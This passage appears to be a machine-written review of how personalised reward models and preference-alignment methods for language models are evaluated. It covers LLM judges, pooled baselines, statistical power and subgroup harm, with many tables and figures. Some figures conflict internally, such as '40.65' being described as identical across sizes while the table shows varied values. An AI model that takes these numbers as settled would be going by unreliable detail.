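LoRe's success on TL;DR may also depend on the labels. Accuracies of 83% to 87% are far above the 60% to 70% that Cai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report for human choices on this dataset. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, so the labels may follow a rule, such as summary length, that divides users into two groups. Pooling works poorly for such users, as the length-labelled variant showed.

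On PRISM, the pooled model has the highest reward accuracy, at 77.9%. The main comparison uses one test pair from each of the 139 users because policy accuracy is slow to compute, and the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 85%. The pooled model's lead of 3.6 points over PReF amounts to five pairs. On all the test pairs, its accuracy falls to 64.5% and its lead to 1.8 points. Chance would rarely produce a 13-point drop with 139 pairs, and every other method drops too, so the single pairs were probably easier than the rest. The pooled model is still the most accurate on the larger set, which is consistent with Cai and colleagues' results.

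Rezk and colleagues call the PRISM results a complete inversion, because VPL has the highest policy accuracy despite a much lower reward accuracy than the pooled model. Their figures support this only for the two smaller language models, where VPL leads by 1 to 2 points. The pooled model leads by less than a point on the two larger ones. Their general finding that reward accuracy and policy accuracy correlate weakly is also less precise than it looks. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. With only eight methods to rank, two unrelated measures would often give values anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a moderate relationship could look weak.

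The tests differ from the conditions under which the methods first succeeded. The version of LoRe with alternating training originally started from a strong off-the-shelf reward model, but here it starts from a 0.5-billion-parameter general language model. PReF's published PRISM results used preferences simulated by GPT-4o-mini, with exactly 50 users judging each of 1,809 pairs, whereas users in the real PRISM data almost never judge the same pair. These differences may explain some failures, but the pooled model had the same small backbone and real data.

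### Pref-LaMP and the titles that researchers wrote

To test generated text directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from a LaMP task in which the system writes a title for a researcher's abstract. The chosen response is the researcher's real title, and the rejected response is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The table gives the ROUGE-1 overlap between generated and real titles for 126 unseen users and four sizes of Qwen2.5.

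| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Few-shot, random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieval few-shot | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |
| Decoding guided by the pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Decoding guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |

Retrieval few-shot with eight examples wins at 3B and 7B. Its 2.9-point lead over LoRe at 7B amounts to about one more shared word in every three or four ten-word titles. At 0.5B, both kinds of few-shot prompting fall below zero-shot, so a researcher who tested only that model would recommend reward-guided decoding. Ryan and colleagues found the same dependence on model size when models predicted choices.

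Rezk and colleagues conclude that practitioners with models of 3B or more should simply prompt with retrieved examples. The comparison supports this against reward-guided decoding, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from personalisation, because it has no test with another user's examples. It also doesn't rule out training the policy itself, because the results for personalised DPO with larger models are unknown. The reported figures are identical to the second decimal at all four sizes (40.65 for ROUGE-1), presumably because the 0.5B results ended up in every table. At 0.5B, personalised DPO slightly beats retrieval few-shot on ROUGE-1 but loses on the paper's two other similarity measures.

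In the ranking half of Pref-LaMP, a model can often find the right title without personalisation, because the rejected title belongs to another paper and the model can check which one describes the abstract. The pooled reward model ranks 85.0% of pairs correctly without any information about the author. A perfect judge of relevance could reach 100%, which would leave no room for personalisation. That personalised methods fail to beat the pooled model here is therefore weak evidence against them. It is also less surprising that ranking accuracy fails to predict ROUGE-1, since knowing which paper a title belongs to is a different skill from phrasing the title as its author would.

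The measures conflict most clearly for a second pooled reward model, which averages its rewards over all tokens. At 7B, it has the highest policy accuracy (78.4%) of any reward-guided method that Rezk and colleagues tested, but the titles it generates are among the worst in the comparison, with a ROUGE-1 score of 38.9, far below zero-shot.

The last two rows of the table are almost the same, although the pooled model's reward accuracy is 85.0% and LoRe's is 65.6%. The averaged per-user networks, with 67.3%, also match them to within 0.05 points at every size. The results would be unlikely to be this close if the different rewards had steered the text. The researchers chose $\lambda$ on this dataset partly for ROUGE-1 and fluency, which may have favoured small weights. If the rewards barely affected the text, the lead of 0.3 to 1.6 points over zero-shot probably comes from another difference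 in decoding, and running the decoder with $\lambda=0$ would again show whether it does. Accuracy could then hardly predict text quality, however good the reward model was.

A personalised reward may perform poorly because of the decoder. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that controlled decoding, a related procedure, did not meaningfully improve Llama 3 8B Instruct even without personalisation. One reward model made the output worse and another barely changed it. A personalised reward that fails in this kind of decoder might still work in best-of-N or in training, so a pooled reward in the same decoder is a necessary baseline.

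### Reward models that judge their own output

Earlier work on reward-guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the text and to judge it. Rezk and colleagues repeated this practice on Pref-LaMP, using each method's reward model to compare the titles it had guided with zero-shot titles.

| Reward model, guiding the 7B model | Win rate by its own judgement | ROUGE-1 relative to zero-shot |
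|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| GenARM, a pooled model that scores each token | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 96.3% | −4.4 |
| Pooled, averaged over tokens | 84.4% | −6.6 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| PReF | 55.5% | +0.4 |
| VPL | 48.4% | −7.9 |

A win rate of 99.9% corresponds to a gain of half a point in ROUGE-1, and a win rate of 96.3% to a clear loss. The decoder searches for text with a high reward, so a high reward shows only that the search worked. If the reward model overrates some feature, the decoder will produce text with that feature and the judge will score it highly. Accuracy on held-out pairs avoids this particular problem because the reward model was not used to write them.

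Rezk and colleagues attribute the high win rates to this kind of over-optimisation, but the ordinary pooled model's win rate may have a more mundane cause. Its titles overlap with the authors' own almost as much as LoRe's do, yet the win rate is 99.9% under the pooled reward model and 73.7% under LoRe's. The pooled model computes its reward from the last token, so a small but consistent difference in how guided and zero-shot titles end could decide nearly every comparison. Under either explanation, the win rate is not evidence that the author would prefer the guided title.

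### A judge with the profile and a judge without it

In personalised evaluation, the judge also needs information about what the user wants. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes the result. Their benchmark has 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, each with a profile of the user in seven broad categories: feedback habits, age, device price, AI use, life stage, region and schooling. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile in the prompt. The judge was a reward model the researchers had trained on cases where a user asked for a second answer, assuming that the second was better.

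When the judge was not given the profile, it preferred the profile-free response in 62.5% of comparisons. When it was given the true profile, this fell to 54.8%, although the responses were the same. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this 7.7-point shift, so the judge preferred the profile-free response in about 59% of comparisons.

Hong and colleagues take this as proof that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user, not just from the presence of profile text. The remaining 43% of the shift, about 3 points, may come from having any profile in the input. Or it may remain because the scrambled profiles were still partly right, since two of the five feedback habits cover 65.6% of the users.

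The profile-free response wins on average in all three conditions. Response length may explain much of this. Six of the seven assistants tended to shorten their answers when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened them, the less often its profile-based answers won (a correlation of 0.96). A judge that generally prefers longer answers would produce this pattern whether or not users shared that preference. Reversing the order of the two responses also changed 9.3% of verdicts, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

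### When the method and the judge share a profile

A judge that sees the user's profile can reward a response for fitting it, but the judge also shares the profile's errors. Suppose a profile is right about what the user wants in 60% of requests. If the method always follows the profile and the judge always picks the response that fits the profile better, the method wins 100% of comparisons, even though the user prefers its response in only 60%. A profile that was right 90% of the time would produce the same score, because the test measures only how faithfully the method follows the profile. A judge without the profile underrates personalised responses, since it penalises any loss of general quality but cannot reward a better fit.

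Hong and colleagues' true-profile condition has this circularity, because the assistants and the judge read the same seven categories. This should bias the judge towards the profile-based responses. They lose anyway, so the result is more convincing than a win would have been, though the doubt about length remains.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast. Its research assistant, MySQA, infers a profile from a scientist's papers and proposes ways to tailor a literature report, such as adding a section on a certain topic. A judge given the same profile compared these proposals with generic ones for simulated users, and picked the personalised ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the model that wrote them. Five real users of an early version liked the two kinds about equally, at around 60% each. This is a small sample,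 and all five preferred the final personalised report to a generic one, but the judge's near-perfect win rate did not show that users might be indifferent to the proposals.

Even a judge that tries to rate personalisation alone can mistake style for knowledge. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a language model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. A judge rated the result 1.78 for personalisation, against 0.81 for an ordinary reply. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, which cannot be right for the second figure.)

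Their benchmark removes this advantage by making the simulated users' tastes arbitrary. Each user has a way of writing, such as enthusiastic or dry, and a hidden table $C$ converts it into preferences about replies. In one run, enthusiastic writers may like persuasive replies, and in another they may dislike them. The judge only rates how strongly a reply shows each trait. If $a_i$ marks the user's way of writing and $J_j(y)$ is the judge's rating of reply $y$ for trait $j$, the reward is the sum of $C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j(y)$ over all $i$ and $j$. For a reply written without knowledge of $C$,

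$$\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j(y)]=\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_i\,J_j(y)]=0$$

because the entries of $C$ are positive as often as negative. A judge that overrates persuasive text helps the reply in some runs and hurts it equally in others. The expected reward of an unpersonalised model is zero, and its expected win rate is 50% when the preferences are symmetrical in the same way.

In these tests, a classifier that read the user's past messages and chose one style instruction beat the unpersonalised model for 64% of users, excluding ties. Retrieving summaries of similar users' preferences gained less than a quarter as much reward. Spohn and colleagues show that the judge's general tastes cannot explain such wins, but a stronger baseline could still narrow the margin. A model trained on feedback from one run could learn the table and, if the new request is in the user's usual style, apply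 it without reading any history.

Other studies give the judge information that the method lacks. Ma and colleagues used the user's own rubric, instead of the history, to score the text that each reward model selected. Shen and colleagues compared inferred profiles with what PRISM users had written in a survey. They also used a judge from a different company than the model under test, in case models favour their own writing, and a judge from a third company gave the same overall ranking. However, changing the company does not help when the judge and the method share a profile.

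*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* uses one model to produce the ratings that the methods read and another, the judge, to decide what the simulated students like. Swapping the two models reversed the ranking of CoLSTIM and the pooled model in three of the four groups, even though the old and new judges agreed fairly closely. The favourite teaching style was the same under both judges for 79% of the 1,050 students. Choosing each student's two styles by the old judge's preferences removed 73% to 85% of the regret of random choices under the new judge, compared with 83% to 87% for the new judge's own selection.

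### How well judges predict real users' choices

Hong and colleagues tested judges on 800 pairs of responses for which real users of the assistant had shown a preference. The first row below covers the judge from their main experiment, and the second covers 18 general language models.

| Judge | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' reward model | 76.9% | 81.9% |
| Prompted language models | 55.1–65.3% | Higher for 17 of 18 |
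| Ten contracted annotators | 82.7% | – |

The profile helped mainly on the 200 pairs that the researchers had classed as differing in style, where the 19 judges gained 10.7 points on average. It made little difference overall on the other 600. Part of the trained judge's advantage may come from having been trained on data from the same kind of logs.

The most surprising result is that the annotators, who saw no profiles, predicted users' choices better than any model did with a profile. Most of these choices therefore seem to reflect shared tastes. Alternatively, the human verification may have raised the annotators' score by removing many pairs on which they disagreed with the user.

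An inaccurate judge distorts win rates even when it has no bias. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons in which users prefer the new method, and $a$ the judge's accuracy, assumed to be the same whichever response the user prefers. The measured win rate is $wa+(1-w)(1-a)$, which can be rearranged as

$$\text{measured}-\frac{1}{2}=(2a-1)\Big(w-\frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

With a judge accuracy of $a=0.65$, about the best of the prompted judges, a true win rate of 70% appears as 56%. Errors of this kind shrink the gap between systems but don't change their order. Errors that correlate with length or a confident tone can reverse the order, and more comparisons do not correct this.

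For MySQA, Balepur and colleagues had 21 users rate their own profiles, proposals and reports in 90-minute interviews, and tested whether judges could predict the users' satisfaction. The users were satisfied with 73% of these outputs, and no judge did better than always predicting the most common answer. In the interviews, the researchers also found nine kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that exaggerate a user's expertise.

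*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.87 between its GPT-4.1 judge and human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts were rating replies meant for somebody else, so the figure shows that the judge applies the rating scheme as experts do, but not whether the user would agree with either. Balepur and colleagues found that of 31 personalisation papers at a major language-technology conference in 2025, 17 used language models as judges and only two studied real end users.

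### Ratings by the users themselves

When real users judge the responses, as in PRISM-X and the FSPO study, researchers don't have to guess what users want. But a user's rating measures how much they like a response, which may differ from how much it helps them. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read six summaries of health research. Experts wrote three of the summaries, and a chatbot wrote the other three based on questions each participant had first asked it. Participants rated the personalised summaries 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale. They also scored higher on comprehension questions, averaging 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones.

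Both measures favoured personalisation on average, but they were almost uncorrelated across people, with correlations no larger than 0.08. With 50 participants, the true correlation could still be about 0.3. Even so, a system tuned only on ratings could please its readers without helping them understand more.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of personalisation, because the two kinds of summary also differed in author, length and style, and only one came with a conversation. Participants also always read the expert summaries first. A closer baseline would have kept the conversation and had the same chatbot write the summary from another participant's questions about the same research.

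## Equal conditions, uncertainty and the users an average hides

Even with the right baseline and a suitable judge, two systems may differ in their underlying language model, the user data they receive or the effort researchers spent tuning them. Any of these differences can produce a lead of a point or two, which is as much as most adaptation methods gain over a pooled model on human preferences.

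### Choosing from the same 64 candidates

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) comes unusually close to a controlled comparison. The task is to explain why an item on Amazon, Yelp or Google suits a particular user. A language model with 7 billion parameters generated 64 candidate explanations from a written summary of the user. Every method then selected from the same 64, so none could score higher by using a better generator. The selected text was compared with the user's own explanation using ROUGE-L, which, unlike ROUGE-1, takes word order into account.

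The researchers' method is a small ranking model that predicts a candidate's ROUGE-L score from the language model's internal vectors for the request, the user summary and the candidate. VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe used the same vectors and about the same number of parameters, 2.8 million.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
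| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

The ranking model and VPL differ by at most 0.13 points, and VPL is slightly ahead on two of the three datasets. Ma and colleagues call this a tie within noise. That is probably right, but they trained with a single random seed, so they couldn't directly measure the noise between training runs. GPO beats both by about half a point.

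Some conditions still differ. The six competitors had an advantage because they also received labelled comparisons from up to eight of each user's past interactions, which the ranking model did not get for adaptation. But they mostly ran with default settings that their developers had chosen for other tasks, which favours the ranking model. Nobody knows whether these differences cancel out.

In a wrong-user control, giving each user another user's fitted parameters or examples changed the score by at most 0.08 points for every trained method, including the ranking model. The language model had already read the user's summary before writing all 64 candidates, so choosing among them could add little personalisation. The ranking model beat the best off-the-shelf reward model on Amazon by 4.8 points in the main experiment, and nearly all of that gain must come from learning what a good explanation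 looks like in this dataset. The comparison with VPL is fair, but it measures how well the two methods learn the task, not how well they use information about the user.

Methods that choose from the same number of candidates can also use different amounts of compute. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the same task, and it beat their largest ranking model on all nine datasets by 0.4 to 2.6 points. But scoring 64 candidates with a reward model of that size takes about as much compute as generating them. With the same total compute, the ranking model could choose from roughly 128 candidates. That might narrow the gap on long answers, though on short texts the ranking model stopped improving after 16 to 32 candidates.

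### What happened in recommender systems

Tuning effort is harder to match than candidates, because papers often include little detail about it. Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on people's past choices, encountered this problem several years earlier.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven. They then repeated the original experiments and added a few simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those the user already liked, trying 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to a simple one.

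On data from the review site Epinions, the neural method placed the right item among its top five suggestions for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everybody did so for 54%. The original paper had not tested this popularity rule, which is equivalent to a population-level model. Another neural method beat the best simple method by 50% on the test data its inventors had published, but the items in those data had a very different popularity distribution from a random sample. On fresh random samples, the neural method found 18.4% of the relevant films, compared with 18.5% for the popularity rule and 29.1% for the best simple method. In two other cases, the released code used the test results to decide how long to train.

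The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. It beat a well-tuned linear model only on some measures, by up to 5%. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reports that simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found the same problem on a popular set of film ratings. The usual baseline was matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for one version of it. Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and reduced the error to 0.7633, just below 0.7634, the best result published in five years of work on that benchmark. Adding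 rating dates and information about who had watched what, both ideas about a decade old, reduced it to 0.7485.

Significance tests had not revealed that this baseline was poorly set up. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for it, while proper set-up improved the published figure by 0.0564. Rendle and colleagues explain that a significance test measures how much results vary within one set-up, not whether the set-up was any good.

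The newer methods might also have improved with better tuning. Rendle and colleagues accept this, and they credit the research on that benchmark with many useful techniques. The results therefore show only that the published comparisons could not establish the value of the new ideas, not that the ideas were worthless. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues mostly ran the neural methods with the settings that the original papers had reported as best, so they did not simply disadvantage the neural methods instead of the baselines.

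Research on personalised alignment is open to the same errors. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, population-level models on the same embeddings differed by more than five points depending on how they were fitted. Weak baselines can also spread from paper to paper, as when several recommendation papers claimed progress because they beat an earlier neural method that simple baselines could match. Similarly, beating VPL, PAL and LoRe on PRISM is weak evidence of progress, because the pooled model beat all three in Cai and colleagues' tests.

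In a fair comparison, researchers try as many settings for the baseline as for the new method, and choose between them on data not used in the final test. Rendle and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, since details that nobody thinks to vary, such as shuffling the training data, can matter too. It also helps to check whether the baseline reaches its best published result on a standard dataset.

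### One dataset name, several tasks

Comparing results between papers is even riskier, because papers use the same name for different tasks. Depending on the paper, PAL scores anywhere from 34 points above a population-level model on TL;DR to below it.

| Study | Source of the labels | PAL | Population-level model | PAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A rule about length | 92.8% | 58.9% | +33.9 |
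| Rezk and colleagues | Two stylistic preferences, probably from a rule | 87.0% | 73.7% | +13.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Human annotators | 61.7% | 61.5% | +0.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, 150 pairs per seen user | Human annotators | 66.5% | 68.1% | −1.6 |

(The studies also differ in their underlying models and in whether they test seen or unseen users, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of this range.)

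Dong and colleagues also use real choices, made by the five most prolific annotators. The length version keeps the posts and summaries but replaces the real choices with a fixed preference for longer or shorter summaries, so its users have no other preferences.

One labelled pair therefore reveals everything about a user. Suppose instead that some real annotators choose the longer summary 60% of the time and others 40%. We would then need to count a user's choices on about 65 pairs to tell which way they lean with 95% reliability. Even if we knew, predictions based on length would be right only 60% of the time.

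The length version is still useful for checking that a method can separate two groups, but it gives almost no evidence of how much the method would help real annotators. When a paper doesn't explain its labels, readers can count how often each user chose the longer summary. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% show that a rule produced the labels.

### How much 139 users can show

Suppose researchers test a method on 139 users with one preference pair each, and it gets 75% right. The standard error, the typical distance between such a result and the method's true accuracy, is

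$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{139}}=0.037$$

or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 68% to 82%.

Rezk and colleagues' main PRISM test, in which the pooled model led PReF by five users, has this design. If two separate groups of users had produced these results, the standard error of the difference would be 5.1 points. But both models answered the same questions, so their errors partly coincide, and a paired analysis can remove the part they share. Let $b$ be the share of users for whom only the first model was right, and $c$ the share for whom only the second was. With $n$ users, the difference and its standard error are

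$$\hat d=b-c,\qquad \text{SE}(\hat d)=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the pooled model alone was right for 13 users and PReF alone for 8, the standard error falls to 3.3 points, and the interval runs from −2.8 to +10.0. The split most favourable to finding a difference would be five users to none. Even then, McNemar's exact test gives a 6% probability of a result at least as lopsided if the models were equally good. A lead of five users therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, however the disagreements are split.

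Detecting small differences takes far more users. If two models disagree on 15% of questions and one is truly 2 percentage points better, researchers need about 2,900 users with one question each for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is more than twice the 1,287 users in Cai and colleagues' version of PRISM.

Asking each user more questions helps, but one person's answers are not independent. The 20 unseen users in Lee and colleagues' version of TL;DR supply about 22,000 test pairs. If every pair were independent, an accuracy of 61% would have a standard error of 0.3 points. But if accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error in estimating accuracy for new users of the same kind is $6/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.3 points, four times as large. More pairs from the same 20 people would hardly reduce it.

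Resampling by user takes this into account. A program draws 20 users at random from the 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the answers of each user it draws. It calculates the difference between the two methods, repeats the procedure several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Drawing individual pairs instead would treat a person's thousandth answer as if it came from somebody new. With as few as 20 users, even resampling by user gives only a rough interval.

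Resampling by user does not measure variation between training runs. That requires separate runs with different seeds, which would have shown whether VPL and the ranking model were tied to within noise.

### Personalisation that arises by chance

Some systems adapt while people use them, and make their choices partly at random. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies one such system in HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app that encourages physical activity. Five times a day, an algorithm decided whether to send each of 91 users a suggestion to be active. It used the user's earlier responses to estimate the probability that sending a suggestion was better than not sending one, then sent it with that probability.

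For one user, the estimated advantage stayed above zero almost from the start, as if the algorithm had learned that this person always benefits from suggestions. For another, it was mostly positive when the user's recent step counts at that time of day had been steady, and mostly negative when they had varied. Chance could produce both of these patterns, even though they look like personalisation. The algorithm's random choices determine what it observes, which then shapes its later estimates and choices, so a few lucky days can start a lasting trend. Among 91 graphs, some will also look striking in any case.

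To test the pattern, the researchers first turn it into a number, such as a score for how strongly a user's estimates depend on steady step counts, and count the users with a high score. They then simulate the whole trial many times as if the pattern weren't real. In each simulation, users respond to suggestions in the same way whether or not their step counts have been steady, and the actual algorithm runs again with fresh random choices. Finally, they compare the real count with the simulated ones.

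As an invented example, suppose 30 of the 91 real users have a high score. If 40 of 500 simulated trials produce at least 30 high-scoring users, chance alone would produce that result about 8% of the time, and the evidence for personalisation is weak. If only two trials do, the evidence is strong. The same comparison for a single user shows whether that person's graph is unusual.

The result depends on how realistic the simulated users are, and it addresses only the randomness of the algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues present the method as exploratory. Passing the test also doesn't show that adaptation helped more than sending everyone suggestions at the same rate. Showing that still requires a population-level baseline.

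The idea also applies to methods that fit weights for each user. These weights would differ between users even if everyone had the same taste, because each fit picks up noise. Researchers could shuffle the preference pairs between users, refit the weights and check whether the original weights vary more between users than the refitted ones.

### Users who lose when the average rises

If 80% of users gain 3 points over the population-level model and 20% lose 7, the average gain is 1 point. A paper would report an improvement, although one user in five would be better off with the population-level model. Averages can also hide users whom the baseline serves badly, such as the user in Dong and colleagues' test for whom the pooled model was right only 35% of the time.

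Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, study this in medical prediction, where models often use a patient's age group, sex or other group membership. They set two conditions for using such data. Write $R_g(h)$ for the error rate of model $h$ on group $g$, $h_0$ for a model without the group data, and $h_g$ for the personalised model when it is told that the patient belongs to group $g$. For every group $g$ and every other group $g'$,

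$$R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_0),\qquad R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_{g'})$$

The first condition is that no group does worse than with the shared model, and the second is that no group would do better by claiming to be another group. These are the population-level comparison and the wrong-user control, applied to each group separately instead of to the average.

In their example on sleep apnoea, adding age and sex lowered the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell most for women under 30, by 11.3 points. But it rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and 2.6 points for women over 60, who together made up 15% of the patients.

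In an invented example from the paper, the personalised model adds one amount to a person's predicted risk if they are young and another if they are female.

| Patients | True outcome | Errors of the shared model | Errors of the personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | Healthy | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | Healthy | 0 | 0 |

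The shared model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. To get the young men and the older women right, the personalised model has to raise the predicted risk for both youth and being female. Young women receive both increases, so the model is wrong about all of them. Total errors fall by about half, but the new errors are all in a group that previously had none. Reward models that add up a few basis rewards could fail in a similar way for a user whose taste depends on a combination that none of the basis rewards captures.

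Giving every group its own model avoids this problem but leaves some groups with little data. On one set of intensive-care records, separate models lowered the overall error by 0.4 points but raised it by 23.3 points for the worst-affected group. With the most common kind of clinical model, Suriyakumar and colleagues found significant harm to at least one group on four of six datasets. They tested 28 groups in all at a 10% significance level, so without a correction for multiple tests, about three could appear harmed by chance.

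### Gaps between groups of users

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measure for language models. The usual training procedure, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a request and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The paper's version, P-GRPO, instead compares each reward with past rewards for similar users. In one test, the model had to use a user's profile and viewing history to pick, from a short list, the film the user watched next. The researchers divided users into clusters by age, gender and occupation.

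| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster | p-value against GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points | – |
| GRPO with separate averages per cluster | 73.7% | 11.2 points | 0.085 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points | 0.054 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points | 0.009 |

(The paper's text gives lower accuracies for GRPO and P-GRPO in what seems to be a similar test, 63.8% and 65.8%.)

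VPL and P-GRPO have almost the same accuracy, but VPL nearly doubles the gap between clusters. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that VPL improves the average by widening the differences between groups, but the wider gap doesn't show that VPL harmed anyone. The gap would grow by the same 10.7 points whether the best cluster gained 10.7 or the worst lost 10.7, with the other unchanged. A method could also shrink the gap by making the best cluster worse. To find out which clusters lost accuracy, readers would need each cluster's change relative to GRPO.

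VPL appears to have corrected more of GRPO's wrong answers than P-GRPO did, and also to have spoiled more of its right ones. VPL's gain is nearly as large as P-GRPO's but has a higher p-value, which in a paired test means that its results differed from GRPO's on more questions, about one and a half times as many if the tests were two-sided. The tests treat questions as independent, although the same user can supply several, so the true p-values are probably higher.

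### When nobody can tell who was harmed

In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) judge personalisation by the smallest gain of any group, a measure they take from earlier work. They prove a lower limit on how often the usual test for such effects must be wrong. The limit depends on the sizes of the groups, the number of personal attributes and the size of the benefit. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible groups, so groups are smaller on average. On some real datasets, they find that no reliable test of the effect is possible.

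The smallest measured gain also tends to be lower than the true smallest gain. If ten groups all have a true gain of zero and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of the ten measured gains will average about −4.6 points.

Individual users are the extreme case, because each group contains one person. Suppose a personalised model and a pooled one disagree on 20% of a user's choices, and personalisation lowers accuracy for that user by 5 percentage points. Detecting the loss with 80% probability takes about 630 test choices from that user. Unseen users in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM have about nine test choices each.

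With nine choices each and the same rate of disagreement, about 34% of users would appear worse off under personalisation even if the two models were equally good for everyone. A paper that reports the share of users who lose should therefore compare it with the share expected by chance. Another check is to split each user's test choices in half and see whether the users who lost in one half also tend to lose in the other.

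Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving groups that do worse with personalisation the shared model's predictions instead. In their data on kidney patients, this removed the harm for two groups of men whose error had risen by 1.9 and 2.7 points. A provider could do the same for individual users, but it would have to choose between the models using different data from the final test. If researchers picked whichever of two equally good models did better on each user's nine test choices, then reported accuracy on those same choices, accuracy would appear to rise by 5.6 points.
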